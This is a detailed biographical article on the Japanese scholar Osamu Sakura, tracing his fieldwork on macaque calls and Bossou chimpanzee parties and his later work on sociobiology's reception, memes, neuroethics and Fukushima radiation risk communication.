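# Osamu Sakura: from Kyoto primatology to the study of science, technology and AI in society

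## Who is Osamu Sakura, and what did he study as a primatologist?

Osamu Sakura (佐倉統, born 1960) is a Japanese scholar who trained in primatology, the study of monkeys, apes and other primates, and then spent most of his career studying how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. He worked at the University of Tokyo for 25 years, until March 2025, and since 2017 has led a team on AI and society at RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute. He has asked related questions about chimpanzees and robots. As a young fieldworker, he asked how human habits of perception determine what a scientist sees in an animal. He later asked why countries respond so differently to the same theory of human nature. He then turned to how they respond to machines that seem partly human, and he has compared such machines with apes.

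### The Kyoto method

Japanese primatology developed at Kyoto University around Kinji Imanishi and his student Junichiro Itani. They treated a monkey troop as a society with a history, and held that observers had to know its members individually to understand it. When Itani studied Japanese macaques at Takasakiyama in southern Japan in the early 1950s, this meant learning their faces, naming them and returning year after year to see which ones rose in rank, which left and which spent time together.

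*Changes in troop membership of the male Japanese monkeys at Arashiyama* (1975), a Kyoto thesis on macaques, shows what this patience made possible. It draws on six years of continuous observation of troops with well-recorded family ties, and describes a male's life as a series of moves. He stays near his mother at the centre of the troop until he is about two, drifts to the edge, joins a neighbouring troop between the ages of four and a half and eight, and enters the centre of another troop as an adult. Counting monkeys without identifying them would not have revealed these moves. Such findings also corrected Imanishi, the school's founder, who had come to think of the troop as closed and self-sufficient. The males' moves showed that it was at most half closed.

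Critics accused the Kyoto school of anthropomorphism, or attributing human character and motives to animals. Some Japanese critics complained that using human vocabulary had made the field popular but also vague. Their concern about vocabulary was reasonable, because a word like "leader" carries assumptions. But the criticism applies much less to the school's records of individual animals, which remain valid whatever words are used to describe the animals. Sakura later raised a similar concern about the word "group", even though it sounded neutral.

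### Training and a doctorate with two dates

By the 1980s Kyoto's primatologists had a large institution of their own, the Primate Research Institute (霊長類研究所). Kyoto University's history of the institute describes a national centre, 25 years old in 1992, with research ranging from groups of wild primates to genes. *Sakura Osamu*, his entry in the grants database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), lists him at the Primate Research Institute in 1987 in a junior assistant's post. Neither that entry nor his Tokyo profiles list his first degree.

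Profiles of Sakura give different dates for his doctorate. Tokyo Forum's conference biography, *SAKURA Osamu* (2021), lists a 1990 doctorate from Kyoto's Graduate School of Science, while the University of Tokyo's staff page, *SAKURA, Osamu*, gives 1992. The later date is almost certainly right. Japan's National Diet Library holds Sakura's *Reconsideration of the concept of group of animals* (1992), which is probably the thesis, and the thesis text cites work from 1991. Its two papers, the first of which is Sakura's *On the Concept of "Group" of Animals*, both carry the address of the Mitsubishi Kasei Institute of Life Sciences near Tokyo, where he was a postdoctoral fellow, so 1990 may be the year he left Kyoto.

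### Accents among macaques

Sakura began by studying Japanese macaques. In 1989 he published a short paper in *Animal Behaviour* on their contact calls, which troop members use to keep in touch. The calls varied between troops, and he proposed this variation as a possible case of the neutral evolution of culture.

The phrase is adapted from genetics. In Motoo Kimura's neutral theory of molecular evolution, most changes in DNA spread through a population by luck, without helping or harming their carriers. If young monkeys learn their calls from the animals around them and copy them slightly inexactly, the calls of two troops that seldom mix will drift apart, much as accents do between villages, even if neither version works better than the other.

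That proposal holds only if monkeys learn the calls, at least in part, and the differences do not affect survival or breeding. Variation between troops does not establish either condition by itself, because troops can differ genetically and one kind of call may carry better in one kind of forest. The evidence on learning has since moved in Sakura's favour. Primatologists long assumed that genes largely fix a primate's calls, but researchers have now reported calls converging within groups of mouse lemurs, Japanese macaques and chimpanzees. It is much harder to show that the differences are neutral, because researchers would have to rule out any advantage.

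### Bossou

Sakura's main fieldwork was in Africa, with Yukimaru Sugiyama. Sugiyama wanted to compare living species to work out how primate societies had evolved, and had started with the Hanuman langur, a monkey few had studied. Sugiyama (1966), in *Sociological Studies of Presbytis Entellus*, reported on two years of research in India, where 38 of the 44 langur groups he surveyed contained both sexes and most of those had a single adult male. In 1976 he began studying the chimpanzees of Bossou, in Guinea, a group of about 21. He learned to recognise all but the dependent infants without using food to attract the group. Sugiyama (2004), in *Demographic parameters and life history of chimpanzees at Bossou*, drew on 26 years of research there.

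According to Sakura, the chimpanzees at Bossou ranged over eight or ten square kilometres of mostly regrown forest and cultivated fields, crossed by busy roads. He worked there from September 1987 to March 1988 and from November 1989 to March 1990, supervised by Sugiyama and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, another Kyoto primatologist. The chimpanzee community had around 20 members, only one of them a fully mature male.

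With Matsuzawa he studied nut-cracking, the behaviour for which Bossou is best known. A chimpanzee there sets a hard nut on a stone anvil and hits it with another stone to get the kernel out. They published an experimental analysis of how flexible this technique is in *Ethology* in 1991. Wild chimpanzees are hard to experiment on, partly because the undergrowth hides them, so during the second season the team put out 20 or 30 bananas a day at a natural opening in the forest to attract the animals and test their tool use there. The chimpanzees came every three or four days and usually stayed for less than an hour.

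Experiments in a forest clearing became central to later work at Bossou. Howard-Spink, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2025), in *Old age variably impacts chimpanzee engagement and efficiency in stone tool use*, used video from this "outdoor laboratory", which had more than 50 stones, to follow five ageing chimpanzees between 1999 and 2016. All five had lived at Bossou since 1976, so Sakura must have known them. The older animals' visits fell from 0.68 a day in the first season to 0.32 in the last, and several became slower at choosing stones or cracking nuts, though others hardly changed. Humle and Matsuzawa (2001), in *Behavioural diversity among the wild chimpanzee populations of Bossou and neighbouring areas*, studied culture by comparing the tool habits of four neighbouring communities.

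*Ecological study on tool-using behavior of wild chimpanzees* (1997), a Kyoto thesis, criticised earlier research on chimpanzee tools for mostly describing behaviour and almost ignoring ecology. It set out to relate tool use at Bossou to the seasonal supply of food. The criticism of the early work seems fair, and a few months of experiments could not have addressed it.

### What makes a party large or small

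Sakura's own interests show most clearly in the other Bossou study. Chimpanzees belong to communities with stable membership, but the members rarely all travel together. They split into temporary subgroups, called parties, which merge and split again over hours or days. The standard explanation was that a tree holds only so much fruit, so chimpanzees compete less for food when they spread out. Sakura thought food could not be the only factor. He examined four likely influences from Jane Goodall's 1986 book on the chimpanzees of Gombe, in Tanzania, which were food, danger, sexually receptive females and infants.

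Sakura defined a party as the animals within a 30-metre radius. When counting party size, he left out youngsters that still foraged with their mothers, so the largest party he could record was nine. He logged each combination of animals at most once a day, dropped any party he had watched for less than half an hour, and noted the animals' activity every ten minutes. He collected 148 party records in the first season and 258 in the second. The second season had more observers, but the spread of party sizes barely changed, and he pooled most of the data.

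As expected, parties were smaller when more of the observations were of feeding. Parties in trees averaged 3.6 animals when at least half of the observations were of feeding, and 5.7 when fewer were. But the correlation was weak (−0.29), and tree size did not predict party size. A fig and an *Antiaris* tree of comparable size drew average parties of 4.1 and 1.4. It is also possible that chimpanzees spend less of their time eating when they are in company.

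The presence of a sexually receptive female had a much stronger effect, though on the makeup of parties rather than their size. In the first season, 96% of parties with a receptive female included a male, compared with 62% of other parties. In the second, the figures were 93% and 54%. Young males normally foraged with their mothers, but they foraged without them more often when a receptive female was present (in 33% of parties compared with 7.5% in the first season, and 40% compared with 28% in the second).

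The roads gave Sakura a natural test of how chimpanzees respond to danger. People who met the chimpanzees there often shouted and ran, and the animals avoided them. A party that reached the road first would often wait in the bush, sometimes calling, until a second one caught up. Parties crossing a road averaged 5.8 animals, compared with 4.5 for parties moving through the forest, and the adult male was present in 66% of road parties and 48% of forest parties. Sakura thought the true gap might be even larger, but one of his reasons implies a smaller gap. He could see chimpanzees better on the road than in the forest, so any animals he missed in the undergrowth would have made the forest parties look too small. His direct observations of parties waiting at the roadside are perhaps better evidence than the averages.

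Mothers with infants tend to keep to themselves at Gombe, but Sakura found no clear sign of this at Bossou. Six Bossou females changed between nursing and cycling over the two seasons. Four of them shared parties with the adult male more when they were cycling and two did so more when they were nursing, but six animals are too few to support a conclusion. Sakura suspected that individual temperament mattered more than having an infant, and that Bossou mothers had little to fear because there was only one adult male and nobody had seen an infant killed.

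Sakura ended by suggesting that the female bonobo's longer sexual swelling might help explain why bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative, gather in larger parties. The usual explanation was again food. He pointed out that more than 95% of bonobo parties at Wamba, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were of mixed sex with receptive females present, compared with 37% and 48% of chimpanzee parties at Bossou in his two seasons. Takeshi Furuichi's later review, *Factors underlying party size differences between chimpanzees and bonobos*, still lists prolonged oestrus as a possible influence, along with the bond between mothers and grown sons and the high status of females.

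The *International Journal of Primatology* published the party study in 1994, and the study's main claim has held up fairly well. Observers who later spent twelve months with the Bossou chimpanzees found that the abundance of wild fruit had no direct effect on daily party size. They also found that raided crops, together with social factors, gave the animals an alternative to splitting up, which Sakura had not measured. His counts look less reliable. In Uganda's Kalinzu Forest, researchers found that the longer they watched a party, the more animals they recorded in it, so they corrected for observation time. Sakura set a minimum time but made no such correction. *How to measure chimpanzee party size* (2020), which compares four methods at Seringbara, also in Guinea, begins by noting that studies still disagree about what drives party size. Differences in how researchers measure it may explain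 some of that disagreement.

### What is a "group"?

The party study is the second paper in Sakura's thesis. In the first, a theoretical paper, he asked what primatologists mean when they say that animals live in groups. He answered that they mean a cluster that a human eye can pick out. If some animals stand closer together and more evenly spaced than the rest, the observer sees a group and gives it a name.

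During the 1984–85 mating season, Sakura studied a troop of macaques in Nagano that outside males kept visiting. He recorded how often each of these males appeared at the feeding ground. The frequencies ranged from high to low without a gap, so there was no clear line between members and visitors. Some visiting males even stay and become members.

For counting animals this hardly matters. For explaining evolution, Sakura argued, it matters a good deal, because natural selection acts on the reasons for gathering, and different reasons favour different sizes. He set out six:

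| Reason for gathering | Party size at which an individual should do best |
|---|---|
| Protection from predators | Large |
| Defence of food and territory | Medium to large |
| Protection from disease | Small to medium |
| Mating | Small to medium |
| Rearing young | Small |
| Feeding | Probably small |

He therefore proposed naming groups by their purpose. One animal could then belong to a feeding group, a breeding group and an anti-predator group at once, with different companions in each. Under this scheme, orangutans are not simply "solitary", because they feed alone but breed in a wider network. The shifting parties of chimpanzees, the nested bands of some baboons and the mixed-species troops of forest monkeys are likewise all ways of adjusting group size to purpose.

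The scheme is elegant, but to call a cluster of monkeys an "anti-predation group" one must already know why it formed, which is usually the thing in dispute. Sakura assumed that natural selection had shaped all groups, but admitted that nobody had strictly proved this and that the advantages and disadvantages of each kind of group had yet to be measured. He did offer testable predictions, for instance that newcomers should join small troops less often than large ones, because one more animal changes a small feeding group more.

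Sakura (1995) presented the argument to philosophers in *What is this Thing Called "Group of Animals"?*, published in the *Annals of the Japan Association for Philosophy of Science*. He traced the standard terms to friendly interactions between animals instead of to spacing, two measures that the thesis had treated as nearly equivalent. He again objected that the terms describe how a group looks once it has formed and depend heavily on the peculiarities of human perception.

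## How did he move from studying primates to studying science?

Sakura made the move gradually, and the two kinds of work overlapped for more than a decade. His *Publication List of Osamu Sakura* includes a 1986 article on the place of sociobiology in Japanese primatology, which he wrote before his first season at Bossou. His study of chimpanzee parties came out in 1994, when he already held a post in a business faculty. In 2000 he wrote a chapter for a book on primate ecology edited by Sugiyama, his former supervisor, in which he examined the field he had trained in and asked how Japanese Japanese primatology really was.

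### Taking sides on sociobiology

Sociobiology explains social behaviour, including human behaviour, by natural selection. Edward O. Wilson, an American ant specialist, made the term famous in a 1975 book. Two other American biologists, Richard Lewontin and Stephen Jay Gould, objected that such explanations could carry the prejudices of present-day society into science and then help justify that society as unchangeable.

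Sociobiology faced a further obstacle in Japan because Imanishi, the founder of the Kyoto school, rejected natural selection as the main cause of evolution and held that the members of a species change together. Sociobiologists start with what an individual animal gains from its behavior, so a primatologist from Kyoto could hardly adopt sociobiology without breaking with Imanishi.

The British palaeontologist Beverly Halstead criticised Imanishi's theory in *Nature* in 1985, and several Japanese biologists replied. Sakura, Sawaguchi, Kudo and colleagues (1986) joined the exchange with a letter, *Declining support for Imanishi*. They cited five recent or forthcoming articles, all in the same Japanese journal, including one by Sakura and one by Sawaguchi. These articles are evidence of a lively argument among some biologists, but they do not show what most Japanese biologists thought.

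In 1987 he published a "defense and extension" of primate sociobiology, and in 1990 an article on the Japanese controversy over applying the theory to humans. So when he later compared how countries had received sociobiology, he was studying a dispute he had taken part in.

### Yokohama and Freiburg

After his postdoctoral fellowship at the Mitsubishi Kasei Institute of Life Sciences, Sakura became an associate professor of business administration at Yokohama National University. The University of Tokyo's staff page dates this post to 1993–2000. NII lists 1994–1999, but its dates come from research grants and could easily miss a year at either end.

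It was an unusual place for a primatologist to work. In 1994–95 he joined a colleague's study of changes in local industries, and he published articles in the university's journal of management studies about sociobiology in Germany and Korea. He also remained a member of Sugiyama's project on West African primates, which ran from 1995 to 1997.

He spent 1995–96 as a visiting researcher at the University of Freiburg in Germany. The biography in an interview with the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), *What kind of convergence of knowledge is required in today's society* (2021), lists his host as the Institute of Computer Science and Social Studies.

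In March 2025, at an event marking his retirement from the University of Tokyo, Sakura described how he moved from primates to science communication. According to Nozomi Ohtsuki's *Event Report* (2025), he traced his research to an interest in continuity and boundaries that began with questions he had as a child looking at the Pacific and Mount Fuji. Animal groups interested him because they serve several functions and change with circumstances. His struggles to get papers published as a graduate student also made him aware of a problem, which Ohtsuki does not specify. He went on to ask similar questions about works of art and their surroundings, and about words and their contexts.

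This explains what he saw as common to his interests, but not why he left primatology. People looking back on their careers also tend to see more continuity than they saw at the time. Still, his early work supports his account to some extent. He could find no clear line between members and visitors in the macaque troop he studied in Nagano, so he had already faced a question about boundaries.

### Comparing countries

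Sakura's main research project at Yokohama, which he led from 1997 to 1999, compared how different countries had accepted or rejected sociobiology. According to his summary in KAKEN, the NII grants database, he interviewed established researchers and doctoral students and analysed how the number and kind of publications changed over time. A smaller project in 1998–99 dealt with how Darwin's theory had spread and changed in East Asia.

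Sakura thanked eight research partners from the United States, Canada, France, the Netherlands, South Korea and China. Two were prominent philosophers of biology. Michael Ruse had founded the journal *Biology and Philosophy*, and David Hull had argued that scientific ideas evolve by a kind of selection. Sakura joined the advisory board of Ruse's journal in 1998 and published a two-part interview with Ruse in 2000.

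The project found that in many countries the first response to applying sociobiology to human beings was strongly hostile. The countries differed mainly in their academic institutions, above all in the state of evolutionary biology. This could matter because, if a country already has evolutionary biologists with posts, students and journals, some of them can test the new theory on animals while others are still arguing about humans. In countries without them, the debate may be almost entirely about humans.

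Reactions to sociobiology varied across Europe, and not all were hostile. In *Revisiting the Left-Wing Response to Sociobiology*, Antti Lepistö (2015) describes how the left in countries such as Hungary and Sweden rejected the theory outright, often on Marxist grounds. But most of Eastern Europe largely disregarded it, and the academic left in Finland took what Lepistö calls a "third way". Local politics may therefore have mattered as much as the strength of biology departments.

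In 1996 Sakura also compared the first and new editions of *Das Prinzip Eigennutz* ("The Principle of Self-Interest"), by the German behavioural scientists Wolfgang Wickler and Uta Seibt, to trace the history of their field in Germany. Because both editions have the same authors and subject, the changes are easy to see. But the comparison cannot easily separate changes in the science from changes in Wickler and Seibt's own views, which is presumably why he followed it with a broader article on the German-speaking countries in 1997.

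He thought anthropology was a good case for further study because it includes both biologists and social scientists. He placed sociobiological anthropology clearly on the biological side. But he acknowledged that he needed more research to explain why anthropology, political science and philosophy had or had not accepted evolution.

### The case of Japan

In 1998, Sakura published *Similarities and varieties*, a paper on how Japan received evolutionary theory, in *Biology and Philosophy*. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Japanese people readily accepted evolution in the late nineteenth century because the country lacked Christianity and therefore religious opposition to the theory. But they used it as a tool of social science, applying it to competition between people and nations, in the manner of the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, and to eugenics, the attempt to improve a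 population by controlling who has children. Evolutionary biology did develop in Japan, but biologists long neglected orthodox Darwinian theory.

So Japan had welcomed the idea of evolution, but its biologists had made little use of natural selection. This history is the paper's main evidence, and it helps explain why sociobiology had an unusual start there. Sociobiology depends on natural selection working through genes, an idea many Japanese biologists had not yet accepted. Some still followed Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics, and they published a journal until 1983. Japanese biologists generally accepted the modern synthesis of genetics and natural selection only in the late 1980s, and the country had no national society for evolutionary studies until the end of the 1990s.

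The timing fits Sakura's finding about academic institutions, but cause and effect could also be reversed. Sociobiology may have helped bring modern Darwinism into Japan by giving people who studied animal behaviour a practical reason to learn it. The 1986 letter against Imanishi came from people who were learning it for that reason.

His point about religion is less useful for sociobiology than for Darwinism, because Lewontin and Gould were not objecting as Christians, and the absence of Christianity would not have protected the theory from critics like them. The claim that Darwin met no religious opposition may also be too simple. In *Darwin, Dharma, and the Divine*, G. Clinton Godart traces how Japanese scientists, philosophers, religious thinkers and political activists creatively reworked Darwinism from the late nineteenth century to the 1960s. Some nationalists came to suspect that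 it was a Western argument for individualism, while others asked whether they could reconcile it with Shinto.

Sakura returned to the subject several times, including in *Darwin's Position in Japanese Society* (2010), written for a collection marking 200 years since Darwin's birth. In a 2008 article, he wrote that Darwin's image in Japan had changed from a symbol for the elite to a symbol of biology.

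### Artificial life and human behaviour

While studying the history of evolutionary theory, Sakura also wrote about attempts to reproduce evolution in computers. Researchers in artificial life build computer systems that behave like living things. In one common design, short programs copy themselves within a limited memory. The copying sometimes introduces errors, and a few of the altered programs copy themselves faster or take up less space. These crowd out the rest, so the programs evolve without anyone designing the later versions.

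Sakura published *Artificial Life in Motion* in 1993 and *Frankenstein's Descendants* in 1995, and also co-wrote a book on artificial life and complex systems. He seems to have interpreted work on artificial life more than he built systems himself. His publication list includes essays on the field's history and culture, one of them linking Frankenstein to Offenbach's opera about Hoffmann, but no paper reporting an artificial-life system of his own.

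In 1997 Sakura worked alongside people who built artificial-life systems, as a member of a research project led by Tsutomu Hoshino at the University of Tsukuba. The keywords that appear to belong to this project in NII's records include robot behaviour, self-replication and neutral evolution. Sakura had applied the idea of neutral evolution to macaque calls in 1989.

Also in 1997, he joined the first of two projects on human evolution under Toshikazu Hasegawa, a psychologist at the University of Tokyo. The first project covered neighbouring sciences as well as evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the human mind as products of natural selection. The second, in 1998–99, covered the theories and facts of human behaviour and their influence on society. Its keywords appear to include homicide, risk-taking, birth order and differences in how parents treat their children.

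Topics like these had made sociobiology controversial, and Sakura was now working on them while also studying the controversy. This gave him access and an understanding of the science that an outside historian might lack. It also gave him a stake in the result, since blaming weak institutions for the resistance to sociobiology reflects better on the field than concluding that its critics were right. He evidently took the social side of the subject seriously. In a 1997 article on human biology, he borrowed the legal term "product liability" to discuss the responsibility of scientists.

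### Memes

The meme, a unit of culture that spreads by copying, linked Sakura's biology to his historical work. The British biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976. People pass on tunes, recipes and slogans, sometimes with small changes, and the versions that are easiest to remember and repeat become common. A meme can spread without benefiting the people who carry it. Sakura explained macaque calls in much the same way, except that he thought no version of a call had an advantage.

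He applied the idea of memes widely. He wrote a chapter on the evolution of curry and pickled shallots, which people in Japan often eat together, and another on ageing as a vehicle for memes. In 1999 he asked whether memes could bridge the gap between the evolution of organisms and that of human culture. His University of Tokyo profile still lists "meme" among his research keywords.

He also used memes to interpret his comparison of countries. In KAKEN he treats a scientific theory as something like a species entering a new habitat. Universities, journals and rival schools make up its "cultural ecological environment". The theory also faces a cultural version of phylogenetic constraint, the biological term for how a lineage's past limits what it can become. Whales, for example, still have to surface to breathe because their ancestors lived on land. Similarly, a country's earlier ideas about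 evolution may limit how its scientists can interpret a new one.

This approach works well for organising a comparison because it directs attention to local conditions and history. It is less clear what it explains that an ordinary historian could not, since one can say that sociobiology fared differently where evolutionary biology was weak without invoking memes. Japan is an awkward example for a theory based on copying. By Sakura's own account, the Japanese turned Darwinism into a social theory, and it is unclear how much an idea can change before it stops being a copy. It is also somewhat circular to use a Darwinian theory of culture to explain why people accepted or resisted Darwinian theories.

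### The books on evolution

Sakura's books for general readers took these interests well beyond biology. The first, *Environmental Problems as Contemporary Thought* (現代思想としての環境問題, 1992), is subtitled "The Symbiosis of Brain and Genes". It followed several essays on genes and the environment in the magazine *Contemporary Thought*, including one called "Beyond the selfish gene", after Dawkins's best-known book. *The Challenge of Evolutionary Theory* (進化論の挑戦) came out in 1997 and in paperback in 2003. He also used its title phrase in the title of a 2002 article on bridging the natural and social sciences.

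Memes became a major theme in *Adventures in Life: Evolution, Memes, and Computers* (1998) and *Genes vs. Memes* (遺伝子vsミーム, 2001), which dealt with education, the environment and ethnic conflict. The later title reflects the theory that genes and memes can conflict. Genes pass from parents to children, but memes can spread between strangers within a day, so a habit or belief can flourish even when it leads people to have fewer children or risk their lives.

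The last of the group, 進化論という考えかた (2002), translates roughly as "the way of thinking called evolutionary theory", and Sakura's own English version is *Evolutionary Theory as a Tool of Thinking*. He later became more cautious about combining disciplines. He told JST in 2021 that when two established fields merge, one plus one may make only 1.2, or even 0.8. He preferred researchers to keep a base in their own discipline and cross its borders when needed.

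NII lists the 2002 book among the results of a project that began in 2000, the year he moved to Tokyo. The project was about how scientific knowledge is produced, distributed and received, and had little to do with evolution as such. Its keywords include brain death, genetically modified food and the public understanding of science.

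## What did he do at the University of Tokyo?

Sakura joined the University of Tokyo in 2000 and spent much of his time studying the relationship between specialists and the public. He looked at how scientists explain their work, what the public makes of it, and how researchers might notice ethical problems while a technology is still in the laboratory. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, he also argued with other scholars of science about how to treat experts in an emergency.

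Sakura worked in the Interfaculty Initiative in Information Studies, which the university set up in 2000 to bring together scholars of information from many disciplines. He started as an associate professor. According to his profile at the university's public policy school, he became a professor in 2007 and was dean of the Initiative from 2015 to 2018. NII's grant records list him as a professor in 2006 and an associate professor again in 2007, so the profile is more reliable. He retired at the end of March 2025. The university's undated staff page calls him a project professor, a title Japanese universities commonly use for fixed-term posts, so he presumably took that post after retiring. NII lists him in 2026 as a professor at Jissen Women's University in Tokyo.

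Ohtsuki describes three discussions that followed Sakura's talk on continuity and boundaries at his retirement event. Mari Oshima talked with him about explaining science to the public, Naoya Sekiya about science and society after the 2011 earthquake, and Hiroshi Harashima, a former dean, about getting disciplines to work together. All three subjects involve the boundary between experts and other people.

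### Science in daily life

Many of Sakura's early Tokyo projects dealt with everyday technology. In 2001–02 he joined engineers who wanted to design wind turbines that suited the local landscape. He later worked with Yurina Otaki on household water, including whether people use less when a meter shows them their neighbours' usage or an emoticon rating their own. He and Yukari Furuta wrote a 2007 book whose title means "science from good morning to good night".

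He also experimented with ways of presenting science. In 2011 he and two colleagues described a "science ogiri", an event they designed to show the audience how science communication works. It was named after a Japanese comedy game in which performers compete to give the wittiest answer to a prompt. One of those colleagues, Marika Uchida, also worked with him on reaching people who might be interested in science but did not yet follow it.

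### Teaching natural selection with paper birds

Sakura had found that Japanese biologists long neglected natural selection, and at Tokyo he looked at how schools taught it. In 2010 he and Takahiro Yamanoi analysed how high-school biology textbooks handled evolution, natural selection, mutation and species. They then studied how much biology lessons changed students' understanding of evolution, working with Masaharu Takemura of Tokyo University of Science, who led a project on new teaching materials.

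The project's best-known exercise is the "origami bird". In the standard version, students make a bird from a drinking straw with two paper loops as wings. They toss a coin and roll a die to decide how each chick's wings differ from its parent's, and then throw the birds. The chick that flies farthest becomes the parent of the next generation. After a few rounds the birds usually fly better, although nobody tried to design a better wing.

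In this version the die changes the wing directly, so a student could think that mutations happen to bodies. In 2012, Yamanoi, Suzuki, Takemura and Sakura revised the exercise so that a change in DNA changed the bird. They reported that the new version improved Japanese students' understanding of natural selection. It still simplifies a good deal, since the students know in advance what counts as success and only the best flier breeds, which makes the exercise a little closer to pigeon breeding than to evolution in the wild.

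### Neuroethics arrives in Japan

Tamami Fukushi (2025), in a briefing on neurotechnology for a Japanese government committee, credits Sakura with devising the Japanese name for neuroethics, 脳神経倫理, when the field reached Japan in about 2005. Neuroethics is the study of the ethical and social questions that brain research raises. It developed after brain scanning became common in the 1990s, and its American founders declared it a field in 2002. Other Japanese names for it exist, and Fukushi now recommends writing the English word in Japanese script.

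Fukushi and Sakura wrote several papers together, including a 2007 survey of neuroethics in Japan with Hideaki Koizumi. In *Towards the Governance of Neuroscience* (2010), Sakura and his other main partner, Nozomi Mizushima, explained why neuroethicists in Japan paid so much attention to the public. Brain science had become fashionable there. Nintendo sold more than five million copies of its "Brain Training" game in 2008, and some neuroscientists had become media stars who gave advice on education, business and personal relationships. Sakura and Mizushima suspected that serious scientists lacked the time, money and knowledge to correct the weaker claims. They therefore wanted neuroethicists to study the scientific community as well as public attitudes.

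Sakura led the team responsible for neuroethics in a national brain research programme that Japan's education ministry launched in 2008. The programme included two groups for ethics and public communication, which was unusual for a national science project in Japan. It involved some 30 institutions and 200 researchers, and its budget rose from 1.7 billion yen in the first year to 2.7 billion in the second. One of its main subjects was the brain-machine interface, which links brain activity directly to a computer or other machine. In an American trial reported in 2006, severely paralysed patients with implanted electrodes had used such interfaces to move a cursor and a robotic arm.

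In a 2008 survey of public attitudes to brain research by Fukushi and colleagues, 1,041 people responded, or 41.7% of those who received the questionnaire. More than 95% thought research on new treatments was important, and about 80% supported work on neural prostheses, including brain-machine interfaces. Support for "mind reading" and manipulating the brain was between 20% and 40%. In early interviews, Sakura and Mizushima found that people accepted neural devices for rehabilitation but wanted limits on their use to enhance healthy people.

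The interviews showed a second gap. The experts thought more accurate information would settle most public worries, and that they were already supplying it through papers, press releases and websites. But the public did not generally read scientific papers. People also expected an expert to answer any question about the brain, while the experts felt responsible only for their own areas. Scholars of science have for years criticised the "deficit model", the belief that public concern comes from missing facts. Sakura and Mizushima noted that both the experts and the public still tended to hold it.

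### Ethics at the laboratory bench

Sakura and Mizushima adapted a consultation service from Stanford University that let researchers raise concerns about where their work might lead while it was still going on. They did this because ethics boards and informed consent do little to help an engineer who has such concerns but works only with signals or animals. The boards usually review a study before it begins, and informed consent protects the people who take part.

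The member of the ethics team who received a consultation request collected the basic facts of the case. The team then decided whether to meet and whether it needed outside expertise. If a meeting was needed, the core members held a consultation, joined by other specialists where necessary. The aim was to adjust research in midstream, when scientists know enough about a technology to see some of its problems but can still change it.

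The team handled nine cases in the first year of trials and had handled eleven by May 2010. Researchers ran into ethical problems at every stage, from planning a study to after publication. Some found a question too hard to settle alone, and others could not tell whether their work raised an ethical issue. They also wanted to know what the public thought.

Mizushima and Sakura (2012), in *A Practical Approach to Identifying Ethical and Social Problems*, then asked how the organisation of the national project affected these worries. They found two relevant features, which they called its "segmented" and "nested" structures. Segmentation might matter because, if one group records brain signals, another decodes them and a third builds the arm, nobody has to think about the whole device. And if each group is part of a laboratory within a national programme, a junior researcher may not know who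 is supposed to deal with a concern. An ethicist who understands the structure can look for questions that no group is addressing.

The method's weakness is that researchers have to request a consultation, and those who see no problem, or do not want to find one, will not. The ethics team was also funded by the programme it was advising, which must have helped it gain researchers' trust but may have made it harder to tell them to stop. Sakura and Mizushima suggested letting members of the public take part in consultations, which might help with both difficulties. The ethics team of Brain/MINDS 2.0, Japan's current national brain programme, also offers researchers consultations.

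Sakura compared countries here, as he had with sociobiology. He wrote about Canada's rise to the top of neuroethics and about the careers of young researchers at the University of British Columbia's neuroethics centre. He also planned a joint seminar with Seoul National University, but the 2011 earthquake delayed it. In his 2012 report to KAKEN, he wrote that workshops had suggested that working adults and university students differ in how readily they accept emerging technologies. This finding was tentative because he had not been able to repeat the workshops, which he regretted.

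### Fukushima and the argument over experts

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and radioactive material spread over the surrounding region. Sakura, Takagi and Iriki discussed the disaster in *Interaction between neuroscience and public*, the final report on a neuroethics project that ran from 2009 to early 2013. They wrote that work on brain research had exposed problems in how Japan governed science and technology, and that the disaster had made some of them tangible.

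One of Sakura's first responses was a 2011 essay on Tadao Umesao and the disaster, published in the magazine *Chuo Koron* and also in English. Umesao, who had died the year before, was an ethnologist from Imanishi's circle at Kyoto and the founding head of Japan's National Museum of Ethnology. Over the next ten years, Sakura kept returning to the question in the essay's subtitle of how "we" are going to deal with science and technology.

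By 2012 his colleagues disagreed about what needed explaining. That year Mamoru Hayashi of the University of Toyama organised a workshop on why communication about nuclear risk kept failing. Hayashi thought the authorities had not properly established people's right to avoid radiation, and stressed that scientists have biases too, sometimes because they are experts. Sakura was asked to address why people fear radioactivity, and Susumu Shimazono, a scholar of religion, why experts underestimate its effects on health. Both questions were loaded, since Sakura's presupposed that public fear needed explaining and Shimazono's that the experts' reassurances were wrong.

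From 2013 to 2015 Sakura led a project on fear of radiation that drew on his background in evolution. One of its themes was error management theory, which holds that natural selection favours the less harmful of two mistakes. Jumping away from a stick does less harm than stepping on a snake, so an animal may evolve to jump too often. Another theme was the idea that disgust helps people avoid infection. Radiation is invisible and contaminates what it touches, so people may react to it as they would to a disease and shun food, or even people, from the affected area. The project's other themes included Twitter, discrimination and the damage that rumours did to Fukushima's reputation.

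An evolutionary account like this may explain people's fear, but it cannot determine whether that fear is excessive. That depends largely on the dose, which Sakura's medical collaborators were measuring. He co-authored a 2016 study of external radiation doses to workers in the restricted area in the third year after the accident. Another study from the same year found that Fukushima residents worried about radiation from land, food and radon. Radon is a gas that seeps naturally out of the ground, so the accident was not the source of everything they feared. In 2015 he also chaired a public meeting in Fukushima City at which psychologists and local people discussed why people dislike radioactivity.

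Sakura summed up his position in the title of a 2015 paper, which called for a "two-front war" on anti-intellectualism and expert paternalism. Anti-intellectualism here means dismissing specialist knowledge, and paternalism means specialists deciding what is good for people without consulting them. The paper appeared in a special feature he edited for *5: Designing Media Ecology*, a magazine whose editorial board he sat on. The magazine also announced an essay for the same issue by Tyson Vaughan, of the National University of Singapore, on moving beyond *bundan*, the Japanese word for the divisions that had opened in Fukushima.

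A year later Sakura criticized his own field, science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and society shape each other. In *優先順位を間違えたSTS* ("STS Got Its Priorities Wrong"), Sakura (2016) accused some STS scholars of putting criticism of radiation experts first after the accident. He saw this as part of the discipline's habit of exposing scientists' biases and paternalism so that other people can have a say. He agreed that this is necessary in ordinary times, but thought that heavy criticism in a crisis would undermine trust in sound knowledge as well as bad, and leave people more confused about the risk to their health.

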